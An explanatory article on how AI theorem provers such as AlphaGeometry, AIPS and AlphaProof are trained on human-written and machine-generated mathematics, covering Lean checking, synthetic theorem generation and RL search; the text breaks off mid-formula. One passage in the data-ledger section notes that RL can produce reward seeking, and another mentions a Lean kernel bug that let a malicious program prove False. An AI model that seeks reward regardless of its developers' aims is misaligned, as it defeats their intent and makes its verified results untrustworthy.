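# Self-generated mathematics and human-written text as training data for AI theorem provers

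## What can a machine learn theorem proving from?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, trace it to the 1950s, when Martin Davis programmed a decision procedure for a simple form of arithmetic and Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems of symbolic logic. These programs followed fixed rules. The number of possible chains of reasoning grew exponentially with the complexity of the proof, so exhaustive search soon became impractical. Recent systems add a neural network trained to propose which steps to try. Developers train it on mathematics that people wrote and mathematics that machines generate and check themselves, usually in some mixture.

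### A proof in words and a proof in Lean

In ordinary language, a proof that "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" might read: "Suppose P and Q both hold. Then Q holds, and P holds, so Q and P both hold." A reader checks the proof by following each sentence and agreeing with it, but this is a weaker test for a long argument. Ju and Dong give the example of a 1994 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that gave a negative answer to the Busemann–Petty problem in convex geometry for dimension four and above. A 1999 paper established the opposite answer in dimension four.

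Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which the same proof becomes a piece of code:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem, declares P and Q as propositions, and assumes `h`, a proof of "P and Q" (the sign ∧ means "and"). The goal, "Q and P", follows the last colon. The second line is the proof. Lean's reference manual describes a proof of "P and Q" as behaving like a pair, so `h.left` is a proof of P and `h.right` a proof of Q. `And.intro` builds a new pair from them in the opposite order. If they were written as `h.left h.right`, the result would be a proof of "P and Q" instead of the goal, and Lean would report an error.

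Longer proofs usually take another form, a series of commands known as tactics:

```lean
theorem swap' (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Here `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P, and each `exact` line proves one of them. Between commands, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the available assumptions and what remains to prove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes tactics as small programs that act on this state. The tactics assemble a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, much like the one-line version above. A small trusted program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the term.

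### What the kernel guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file declares or imports. The kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the system's soundness, according to Lean's manual. A faulty tactic may fail or waste time, but the kernel still checks any proof term it produces.

Lean proofs still require some care. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, so a theorem can look finished while a lemma it relies on is incomplete. A built-in command reveals such gaps by listing the axioms on which a theorem depends; an ordinary complete proof needs at most three standard axioms. The kernel can also have bugs. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of False, from which every other statement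 follows. They treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and for high-risk cases the Lean manual recommends running the proof in isolation and passing it through a second, independently written checker.

Checking a proof cannot establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who writes "a − b + b = a for all a and b", with natural numbers as the variables, has therefore written a false statement while thinking of a true one. Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice, because any conclusion follows from them and the kernel will accept a correct proof of a worthless statement. The Lean manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and it lists human error in the statement as a remaining risk even after the strictest checking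 procedure.

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. Its weak point is faithfulness, or whether the formal statement captures the intended meaning. Success varies greatly with the material. Ju and Dong cite a translator, Herald, with over 96% accuracy on a standard set of competition problems, but *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites FormalMATH, a dataset whose check for meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that already satisfied Lean's syntax. Research mathematics is harder still. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) began with 832 public Lean projects and kept 171, dropping the others for incomplete code, misformalization and similar faults. The remaining projects still had 4,076 recorded differences between the Lean code and the text it was meant to express.

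A mathematician who wants to know whether a published theorem is true needs a faithful formal statement of it. Hubert and colleagues point out that a machine can still use an unfaithful translation for practice, because it is a definite formal problem that the machine can try to prove or disprove.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Nearly all language models start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a short word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. A model that predicts "holds" after "suppose P and Q both hold; then Q" has picked up some logic along with the English. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text supplies them, so pretraining can use almost anything people have written. Its weakness for mathematics is that it teaches the model what mathematicians tend to write next, without testing whether a continuation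 is true.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. For a model that works in ordinary language, these might be problems with step-by-step solutions. For a Lean prover, they can be pairs of a proof state and the tactic that an expert applied there. In the example above, the state with assumption "P and Q" and goal "Q and P" is paired with `constructor`. By imitating the examples, the model quickly learns the syntax and the common moves, but it learns only from the examples supplied, and a person or another program must first produce them.

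In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. This requires no worked solutions, and the model may find proofs that nobody wrote down. It does require a supply of problems and a reliable score. Where the answer is a number, a program can compare it with the known one. A proof in prose needs a competent reader, human or machine, and both make mistakes. Ju and Dong therefore count dependable feedback among the main advantages of formal systems for AI. Lean can check every step of a proof, even for problems whose answers nobody knows. Supplying the problems is a separate difficulty. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always starts from the same empty board and can reach every position it needs from there. Mathematics, as Hubert and colleagues note, has no such universal starting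 point, so an RL prover needs a large and varied stock of statements.

### Much prose, little Lean

Fine-tuning examples and problem statements in Lean are both in short supply. The largest source is Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, counted 2.358 million lines and 254,173 declarations, meaning theorems, definitions and similar items that an author wrote. Ju and Dong give a larger total for an earlier date, with over 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions in December 2025. Most of the difference is probably because Asher and Pellegrino leave out aliases and items that Lean generates automatically. They class Mathlib as human-written because people review every contribution, although AI tools may have drafted some of it. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes Mathlib's growth as linear and attributes this to the strictness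 of its human reviewers.

There is far more ordinary mathematical writing than formal mathematics. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) extracted 9.2 million theorem statements, nearly all from preprints, and compared that total with the roughly 230,000 Mathlib theorems indexed in earlier work. The ratio is about forty to one. It leaves out papers that the extraction software could not parse, though some of the 9.2 million statements no doubt repeat each other.

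The gap is wider when measured in raw text. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an open corpus of 371.6 billion tokens, with 279 billion from web pages, 28.1 billion of computer code and 64.5 billion of synthetic text. Two other open collections are similar in scale, *Nemotron-CC-Math* with 133 billion tokens and *UltraData-Math* (2026) with more than 290 billion. Mathlib's size in tokens depends on how the text is split, but at a guess of twenty tokens a line it would be under 50 million, which would make MegaMath several thousand times larger. The imbalance was similar for Hubert and colleagues, who pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text and fine-tuned on about 300,000 pairs of state and tactic from Mathlib.

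AI systems have begun to write large amounts of formal mathematics. Tau Ceti is a Lean library that AI systems write with little line-by-line human review. In Asher and Pellegrino's comparison, it had 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. Lean Pool, the archive that Ilin describes, holds 3.2 million lines from 211 projects. AI wrote 102 of those projects, people wrote 70, and the two wrote 39 together. The shortage is therefore no longer in lines of Lean.

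It is less clear whether machine-written Lean is as good to learn from as Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino found that the AI-generated libraries state 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate facts inside each proof, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. Any other proof that needs one of these facts must prove it again. The AI-generated libraries also mark 14 to 37% of their declarations as private, so that no other file can use them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-written ones. Some of this difference comes from what the libraries are for rather than who wrote them, since Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has a similar internal structure. However, the archive does not have the high share of private declarations.

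### The data ledger

Each stage of training uses different inputs, and a system may take one input from people and another from a program. Training must supply four things, which a simple table can track.

| Entry | What it gives the system | Human sources | Machine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background text | Familiarity with language, notation and common arguments | Papers, textbooks, forum answers, code | Text that a model wrote or reworked |
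| Problem statements | Something to attempt | Exercises, competition problems, conjectures | Statements that a program generates or varies |
| Proofs | Examples to imitate | Published solutions, Mathlib | A rule-based program's derivations, the system's own successes |
| Verdicts | A signal of success or failure | Graders, answer keys | The Lean kernel, another model |

"Trained without human data" can refer to any one of these rows. Most often it means that the system was not trained on human proofs. This is true of AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's prover for olympiad geometry, because a program generated its training theorems and their proofs. The phrase could also mean that no person graded the attempts. In the main training phase of AlphaProof, the Lean prover that Hubert and colleagues built, Lean checked the attempts. However, AlphaProof had already been trained on human text and on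 imitating human proofs. A third meaning is that the system invents its own problems, even if it was first trained on human text. In the strictest sense, the phrase means that a network starts from random settings and never processes any text written by a person. General models, the broad language models behind chatbots, don't meet this definition because they train on human text before they train on their own attempts.

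Some entries are best labelled "both human and machine", with a note of who did what. Most of MegaMath's synthetic portion, for example, consists of blocks of text and code that language models generated from web pages, so the source material is largely human but the wording is the models'. A competition problem that a model has translated into Lean is mixed in the same way.

All four rows also depend on human work. People chose Lean's logic, wrote its kernel, and decided what "prime" or "continuous" should mean in Mathlib. Ju and Dong observe that systems in the style of AlphaGeometry typically rely on a symbolic engine built for their domain, a program that derives new facts by fixed rules, and people wrote those rules. A chess program that learns by self-play also takes its rules from people, but those rules fit on a page or two, and Mathlib is far longer. When a prover finishes a proof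 by citing a Mathlib lemma, it relies on the human proof of that lemma without having seen it, so a one-line proof may depend on years of other people's work. Even a system whose ledger has "machine" in every row therefore relies on a large amount of human work, and that amount differs from one system to another.

The ledger bears on two questions. The first is which source has carried theorem-proving skill further by December 2026, and the comparison has to allow for differences in model size, computing budget and date as well as data. The second is whether avoiding human data makes a system safer. The argument that it does rests mainly on background text, because a network that has never processed human writing has had little chance to learn about persuasion, deception or the people who oversee it. This argument doesn't apply to a prover that learned from machine-made proofs after ordinary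 pretraining, even if its developers call the training "synthetic". Some hazards may also come from a different row of the ledger. RL can produce reward seeking, a learned tendency to pursue a high score for its own sake, regardless of what the developer or user wanted. That risk comes from training on verdicts, which a system without any human text would need just as much.

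## How did AlphaGeometry learn from theorems no human wrote?

AlphaGeometry proves theorems of Euclidean plane geometry. Few human proofs of these theorems exist in a form that a computer can check, because Lean describes olympiad geometry poorly and the specialised geometry languages cannot express many human solutions, such as those that use complex numbers. To get around this shortage, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, used a program that makes up theorems and proves them. They then trained a small language model only on the results.

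### Why a prover needs extra points

In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal, but AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine can't prove this using only the points A, B and C. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates triangles ABD and ACD, which have three pairs of equal sides. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. D is an auxiliary construction, an object that the proof introduces and that isn't in the original problem.

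A program can work out the consequences of given facts mechanically, but there are infinitely many points it could add to a diagram. Earlier geometry provers chose points using rules of thumb that people wrote. The geometer Shang-Ching Chou and co-workers supplied 18, including one that extends AO beyond O by its own length when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. Trinh and colleagues wanted a model to learn where to put new points without human examples.

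### Making a theorem in four steps

The generator begins with a random diagram. It draws constructions uniformly at random from a fixed list, with entries such as the midpoint of two points, the incentre of a triangle, or a point X that makes the angle ABX equal to a given number. It adds one object at a time, which prevents premises that contradict each other. Suppose it draws the following:

- a triangle ABC;
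- a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB;
- the point D where line BH meets AC, and the point E where line CH meets AB;
- the midpoint M of BC.

Next, the symbolic engine derives every fact it can. One half, the deductive database, holds if-then rules about relations such as "these three points lie on a line". The other half does algebra, writing equal angles as linear equations between the directions of lines. It takes logarithms to make equations between ratios linear too, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, then derives consequences that no single rule contains. For example, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d together give b = d. The two halves exchange facts until neither can add another, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Because the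 algebra is linear, the engine cannot derive Pythagoras's theorem, which adds squares of lengths.

If the triangle in the example is acute, the engine can reason as follows. The angles BDC and BEC are both right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle. The angles ADH and AEH are also right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on another. Angles on the same chord are equal, so ∠DBC = ∠DEC in the first circle and ∠DEH = ∠DAH in the second. Since H lies on CE, ∠DEC and ∠DEH are the same angle, so ∠DAH = ∠DBC. Triangle BDC has a right angle at D, so ∠DBC = 90° − ∠ACB. AH therefore meets AC at an angle of 90° − ∠ACB, and BC meets AC at ∠ACB. The third angle of the triangle formed by these lines is 90°, so HA is perpendicular to BC.

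The engine derives a web of facts without a target theorem. The facts include "HA is perpendicular to BC" and "B, C, D and E lie on one circle", and any of them can serve as the conclusion of a theorem.

Traceback then finds the premises that a given conclusion depends on. The engine records how it reached each fact, and traceback follows these records from the conclusion back to the sampled premises. In the example, M never appears on this path, so traceback leaves it out. The result is a triple (P, N, G(N)), where N is the conclusion, P is the set of premises it needs, and G(N) is the graph of deductions that connects them. For an algebraic step, traceback solves a small optimisation problem to find the fewest input equations that combine to give the result.

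A proof can still contain unnecessary points after this, so the generator deletes each subset of the extra points in turn, reruns the engine, and keeps the smallest proof that works. This pruning could shorten even the orthocentre example, which Trinh and colleagues illustrate with both D and E. D alone is enough, because triangles ADB and HDC are similar and their proportions lead to ∠DAH = ∠DBC without circles.

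The final step creates the auxiliary constructions. The conclusion involves only A, B, C and H, which can be drawn from the triangle and the two perpendicularity conditions without D or E. Trinh and colleagues call the premises that define D and E the dependency difference. The generator moves these premises from the statement into the proof, which now begins by constructing D and E. The theorem is now that if a triangle ABC and a point H satisfy BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB, then HA ⊥ BC. This is the fact that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point, the orthocentre.

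The random diagram contained points D and E from the start, so the engine did not have to add them. A solver has to add them only because the generator removed them from the statement. The model trains on many such examples, each giving a problem with points missing, followed by the points that make the proof possible.

### A hundred million theorems and a small model

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours. It sampled nearly 1 billion sets of premises and produced about 500 million proofs. After the program rewrote these in a standard form and removed duplicates, 100 million distinct theorems remained. Only 9 million involve an auxiliary construction. The longest proof has 247 steps and two added points, but only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad test.

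Some of these theorems were already known. The list of constructions includes centroids and excentres, so random draws sometimes produce the premises of a famous result. Nearly 20 of the 231 textbook and competition problems in an existing collection appeared in the synthetic data. None of the 30 olympiad problems in the main test did, so AlphaGeometry could not have memorised their solutions. Most of the generated theorems lack the symmetry that people like in a geometry problem.

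The language model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, too few for ordinary English. It started from random weights and, in pretraining, learned to predict the text of all 100 million examples, each written as premises, conclusion and proof. It was then fine-tuned on the 9 million examples with auxiliary constructions. The full system solved 25 of the 30 test problems, compared with 23 without fine-tuning and 21 without pretraining. Most of the pretraining examples contain no auxiliary constructions, so pretraining probably helps by teaching the model what the engine can prove unaided, and therefore where the engine needs help.

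### How the model and the engine share a proof

On a new problem, the engine first derives everything it can from the given facts, and the search ends if the goal is among the results. Otherwise, the language model takes the problem as a line of text and outputs one construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine adds X to the diagram and derives everything again. This repeats until the engine derives the goal or the search has gone through 16 rounds.

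The system searches many lists of constructions in parallel. The model proposes 32 continuations for each partial list, and a beam search keeps the 512 lists that the model rates most probable. Four GPUs run the model for each problem, while a shared pool of 10,000 CPUs runs the engine on the candidates. The engine writes all the deductions, so a badly chosen point wastes time but doesn't add a false step to the proof.

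Trinh and colleagues tested the system on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. They adapted the geometry problems set since 2000 that their specialised language could express, about 75% of the total. It could not express geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems in the resulting test, IMO-AG-30. The engine alone solved 14, or 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, OpenAI's general model at the time. With human rules of thumb for adding points it solved 18, even though Trinh and colleagues gave it 250 parallel workers and an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing resources. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, based on an approximate conversion of contest marks.

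AlphaGeometry's advantage over hand-written rules was smaller on easier problems. It solved 98.7% of the 231 textbook and competition problems, compared with 92.2% for the engine with human rules of thumb.

Readers can follow AlphaGeometry's proofs, and a coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems. Traceback also showed that one condition in the translated version of a 2004 problem was unnecessary, which gave a slightly more general theorem. However, in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the published proof of problem 1 from 2020 assumes without justification that three points lie on one line. They therefore put AlphaGeometry's score at 24.

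A bug of this kind is more serious here than in Lean, where a separate kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. In AlphaGeometry, the same program finds the deductions and checks them. Its rules are also hard to audit. *Newclid* (2024), which presents an open replacement for the system and describes the original code, reports that some of the engine's rules are written into the program and missing from the files meant to list them.

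### AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, kept the generator's basic design but scaled it up. The random diagrams are up to twice the size of the old ones, and the longest proofs have up to ten times as many steps. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of which include auxiliary points, compared with 9% before. The generator also produces a new type of statement about movement, such as "when X moves along this line, Z moves along a fixed circle".

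Pruning larger diagrams by trying every subset of points became impractical, because the number of subsets doubles with each point added. AlphaGeometry2 instead tests one point at a time, starting with those on which no other point depends, and discards a point if the engine can still prove the conclusion without it. The number of checks then grows only in proportion to the number of points.

Chervonyi and colleagues continued to start from random diagrams. Unlike the developers of the rival system TongGeometry, they avoided using human problems as seeds, because they wanted to rule out test contamination and to reach theorems that people might not think of.

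The specialised language now covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The engine's core runs more than 300 times faster, and the engine can now reason about points that have different names but coincide. The language models now use the architecture of Gemini, Google's family of general models, and they receive a list of facts the engine has already derived before they propose a point. Several searches now run in parallel and share what they prove.

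The 45 IMO geometry problems from those years became 50 in the system's language, since some split in two. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50, compared with 27 for the first AlphaGeometry and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. It also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used. With a single search set up like the first system's, it solved 38 of the 50. The new engine alone solved 16, only two more than the old one, so most of the improvement does not come from stronger rules. It is hard to tell how much comes from the better training data, because the model, the search and the engine's speed also changed.

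The language cannot express six of the eight unsolved problems. The other two need techniques that nobody had programmed into the engine, such as inversion, which turns certain circles into lines.

### Who supplied what

| Entry | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background text | None; the model started from random settings | None for some models; human mathematics for others |
| Problem statements | Machine: random draws from a human list of constructions | Machine: the same method, with larger diagrams |
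| Proofs | Machine: the engine's deductions, after traceback | Machine: the same |
| Verdicts | Machine: the engine admits only what it can derive | Machine: the same, again with no reinforcement learning |

The first AlphaGeometry was very nearly "trained without human data" in the strictest sense, since its network's training data contained no sentences or problems written by people. Some of AlphaGeometry2's models, however, had already trained on human mathematics. Such a model did no better alone than one trained from scratch, but the two proposed different points and together solved more problems.

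In both AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry 2, the symbolic engine determines which steps are valid while the training data is being generated, and every proof in that data consists of steps the engine derived. Neither system trains on scored attempts, as a system would in reinforcement learning. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, along with breaking problems into smaller ones, might solve the remaining problems.

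Outside the four rows, people supplied the engine's algebraic methods and its deduction rules, 75 of which Chou and co-workers had published. They also chose the list of constructions, which determines what kinds of diagram can occur, and designed the language for stating problems. All of this is tiny compared with Mathlib, but it contains much of what a geometer would call geometry.

People also translated the test problems into that language. AlphaGeometry2 partly automated this step. Given several dozen human translations, Gemini correctly formalised 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. A later version solved the geometry problem at the 2025 IMO from its English text in 20 seconds. Such a system depends on human writing when it reads the question, whatever its prover trained on.

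### How much did the learned data add?

The increase from 14 to 25 solved problems suggests that the synthetic theorems accounted for 11 of AlphaGeometry's solutions. Later work that used no learning gives a lower estimate.

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, turns geometry problems into algebra. It gives each point coordinates, writes the premises and conclusion as polynomial equations, and eliminates variables step by step to see whether the conclusion follows. It produces no argument that a person would recognise as geometry. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it on a laptop and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the problems. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each.

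Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine and stopped when either succeeded. This combination solved 21 problems with a limit of five minutes each, which cut AlphaGeometry's lead over the best system without machine learning from seven problems to four. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry had missed, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27.

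HAGeo, Duan and colleagues' system, is a harder test because it does the language model's job of adding points without using a neural network. Its engine is of the same general type. The program calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet in one point, a midpoint that lies on a circle, or the foot of a perpendicular that falls on another line. It picks some of these points at random, adds a few arbitrary ones, and reruns the engine. With up to 4,096 such attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30. With purely random points instead, it still solved 25.

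| System | Training data for the point-adding part | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Engine with human rules of thumb | None | 18 |
| Engine with Wu's method | None | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million synthetic theorems | 25, or 24 by the count of Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | None | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 100 million synthetic theorems | 27 |
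| HAGeo | None | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 300 million synthetic theorems, plus human mathematics for some models | 30 |

The random result does not show that AlphaGeometry's model had learned nothing, because Duan and colleagues also rewrote the engine. Their version averages 1.75 seconds on the test problems, compared with 42.77 for the original, so it can try many more diagrams in the same time. It can also handle coinciding points. They did not run AlphaGeometry's model with the new engine, so their results don't separate the effect of good guesses from the effect of quick checking.

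Their larger comparison has a similar weakness, because they cut AlphaGeometry's beam from 512 to 16 and its depth from 16 rounds to 8 to fit it onto one 64-core machine. They collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from users of a Chinese mathematics platform. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of these, random points solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263 with 2,048 attempts or 287 with 8,192. These results are a fair measure of each method on modest hardware, but weaker evidence about AlphaGeometry at full strength. Among the 114 harder problems, rated 4 to 6, AlphaGeometry solved 15, as did random points with 2,048 attempts, while HAGeo solved 34.

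The 30-problem test was probably too easy to show much about learned insight. Its average difficulty is 2.85, compared with 3.47 for the larger collection on the same scale. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when Trinh and colleagues limited it to two rounds of construction, or when they trained it on a fifth of the data. If one or two well-placed points are enough for most problems, a quick engine can find them by trying thousands. AlphaGeometry2 gives stronger evidence for learning, because its models raised the number solved from 16 to 42 on the full set of 50. But one model with a single search already solved 27 after only 250 training steps, about 200 million tokens. HAGeo has no score on those 50 problems.

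Synthetic theorems were therefore enough to train a small network from scratch to olympiad level in geometry, but they were not necessary to reach that level on the original test. A human-designed engine did much of the deduction in all of these systems.

### Why the recipe did not spread

Trinh and colleagues present their method as a general framework. They say a new subject would need an implementation of its objects and definitions, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine that derives consequences, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Geometry already had most of these from decades of work on geometry software and deduction rules. Combinatorics did not, since its problems are hard even to state formally. Building a strong engine for any new subject also takes deep expertise.

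Another advantage of geometry is that deduction eventually stops. A diagram with a fixed number of points allows only finitely many statements of the kinds the engine considers, so the engine eventually runs out of new ones to derive. In algebra, deduction can go on forever. From a² + b² ≥ 2ab one can derive a² + b² + 1 ≥ 2ab, then a² + b² + 2 ≥ 2ab, and so on, each weaker than the last.

*Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) applies a related approach to inequalities. Its system, AIPS, starts from thousands of random symmetric expressions in three or four variables. It applies standard results such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (for two non-negative numbers, (x + y)/2 ≥ √(xy)) and links the new inequalities into chains. To limit the output, it discards any inequality that can never become an equality, since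 such a bound is looser than necessary. It also prefers short expressions and stops after at most 25 rounds. In eight hours on 32 processors it generated 191,643 theorems, and the organisers of a big city's mathematical olympiad chose one of them as a contest problem.

AlphaGeometry's neural network adds new objects to a problem, while the one in AIPS estimates which goals will be easiest to prove. At each step, the AIPS engine rewrites the current goal into many alternatives for the network to assess. The network first learned to predict a simple measure, the depth of nested operations in an inequality. AIPS then improved it by working through about 1,000 generated problems in order of difficulty, treating goals on a successful proof as good examples and abandoned goals as bad ones.

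With 90 minutes per problem on one processor core, AIPS solved 10 of 20 olympiad inequalities. Its engine solved 4 with a plain exhaustive search and 7 when the depth measure guided it directly. The network solved 7 before it was trained on the generated problems, so that training accounts for the other three. However, 20 problems is a small test, and the scale is far below AlphaGeometry's.

In geometry, a longer chain of deductions tends to produce a harder theorem. Wei and colleagues found that in their system for inequalities, a long chain often ended in a trivial result. Hard olympiad inequalities usually need only two or three well-placed applications of a known theorem. Scaling up the generator, which helped AlphaGeometry2, is therefore less obviously helpful for inequalities.

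AIPS also depends on what people put into its engine: six well-known inequalities, dozens of rules for rearranging expressions, and procedures for recognising where a theorem applies. Wei and colleagues describe writing these by hand as time-consuming, and the system cannot propose new definitions. Geometric inequalities require similar work. Chervonyi and colleagues drew up dozens of rules about order, convexity and angle sizes that their engine would need to attempt such problems, but left all of them out of AlphaGeometry2.

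## Which parts of AlphaProof's training were human and which were machine-made?

AlphaGeometry and AIPS each depended on a symbolic engine that people had built for one subject. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for the rest of olympiad mathematics, works in Lean, whose kernel can check a proof in any subject that someone has defined there, so its developers did not need a new engine for algebra or number theory. Unlike those engines, however, Lean does not generate theorems to prove. Hubert and colleagues took the problems from people and had the system find the proofs itself.

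### What the network learned before its first attempt

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as AlphaGeometry's model. Given a Lean proof state, it writes candidate tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Hubert and colleagues call this estimate the value.

AlphaProof's network was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of human-written code and mathematical text, which it went through some 50 times. The developers left out all Lean code, which kept the network from memorising formal proofs of the test problems. The corpus may still have included solutions to old competition problems in ordinary language.

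The 300,000 fine-tuning pairs from Mathlib contain roughly 5 million tokens of tactics, a sixty-thousandth of the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning took only 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's machine-learning chips running for a day). The network also learned its first value estimates from these pairs, because the number of steps remaining is known at every point in a finished proof.

An RL prover cannot easily skip these stages. Kripner and Straka (2026) kept both in *NanoProof*, a small open version of AlphaProof's design, reasoning that writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. A network with random weights would mostly write strings that Lean rejects, leaving RL with almost no successes to reinforce.

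### Turning a million problems into eighty million

Hubert and colleagues collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language and translated them with a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained this translator in three steps:

1. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, from pre-algebra to IMO level. For about 50 of them, the experts also wrote out the reasoning behind the translation.
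2. Gemini imitated those 50 explanations to write reasoning for the other translations. After the developers discarded the badly formatted ones, they had about 7,000 training examples.
3. The translator repeatedly translated problems for which a correct Lean version already existed. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that the new statement and the correct one were equivalent. Translations that passed went back into the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

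The third step avoids the weak point of autoformalization, which is that Lean cannot compare a formal statement with an English sentence. Lean can check a proof that two formal statements are equivalent, so a translation can be checked mechanically if a correct formal version exists.

The final dataset held about 80 million Lean statements, an average of 80 for each source problem. The developers sampled several translations of each problem and translated the whole collection again as the translator improved, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. For problems that ask for an answer, such as "find all n", they collected plausible answers and wrote them into the statements. They also added about 3,500 problems that people had formalized and removed source documents that closely resembled any test problem.

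Three Lean experts judged the translator's single best attempt at each problem correct for 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, a hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Many of the source problems were probably easier than these, but earlier versions of the translator were weaker. Probably millions, and perhaps tens of millions, of the 80 million statements differ in meaning from their sources.

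### Why a wrong translation is still a usable problem

Suppose a source problem asks for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, which is true. A translator that drops the upper limit produces this:

```lean
theorem translated : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  sorry
```

This is the claim that the expression is prime for every natural number n. It is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. As a translation it is useless, but Lean can check a disproof of it:

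```lean
theorem disproof : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The sign ¬ means "not". The first tactic assumes the false claim, and the second applies it to 40. The third, `norm_num`, does the arithmetic and shows that 1,681 isn't prime, which contradicts the assumption. Training on this proof gives a network practice in looking for a counterexample.

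Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so an error in translating the problem can't make the check wrong. A model trained by comparing its final answers with a published key lacks this protection, because if a question is garbled but keeps its old answer, the model would be rewarded for the wrong result.

Bad translations still make training less useful. A statement with contradictory assumptions may have a two-line proof from which the system learns almost nothing, and a mistranslated graph problem may become an exercise in arithmetic, so the system practices arithmetic instead of graph theory.

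### One attempt in the main RL phase

A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to try to prove or disprove it, with equal odds. To disprove a statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof of its negation.

The search builds a tree with the statement at its root. In each round, it follows a promising path down to a proof state it has not yet explored. The network proposes six tactics there, and Lean runs them and discards any that fail. The surviving tactics lead to new states, and the network's value estimate passes back up the path to inform later rounds. On the way down, the search picks the tactic a from state s with the highest score:

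Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a from state s, and the sum runs over all the tactics b available in s. π is the probability the network assigned to the tactic, and c(s) is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. Q is 0.99^(k − 1), where k is the estimated number of tactics still needed, so a state five tactics from the end scores 0.96 and one fifty tactics away scores 0.61. The rest of the formula raises the score of tactics that the search has rarely tried.

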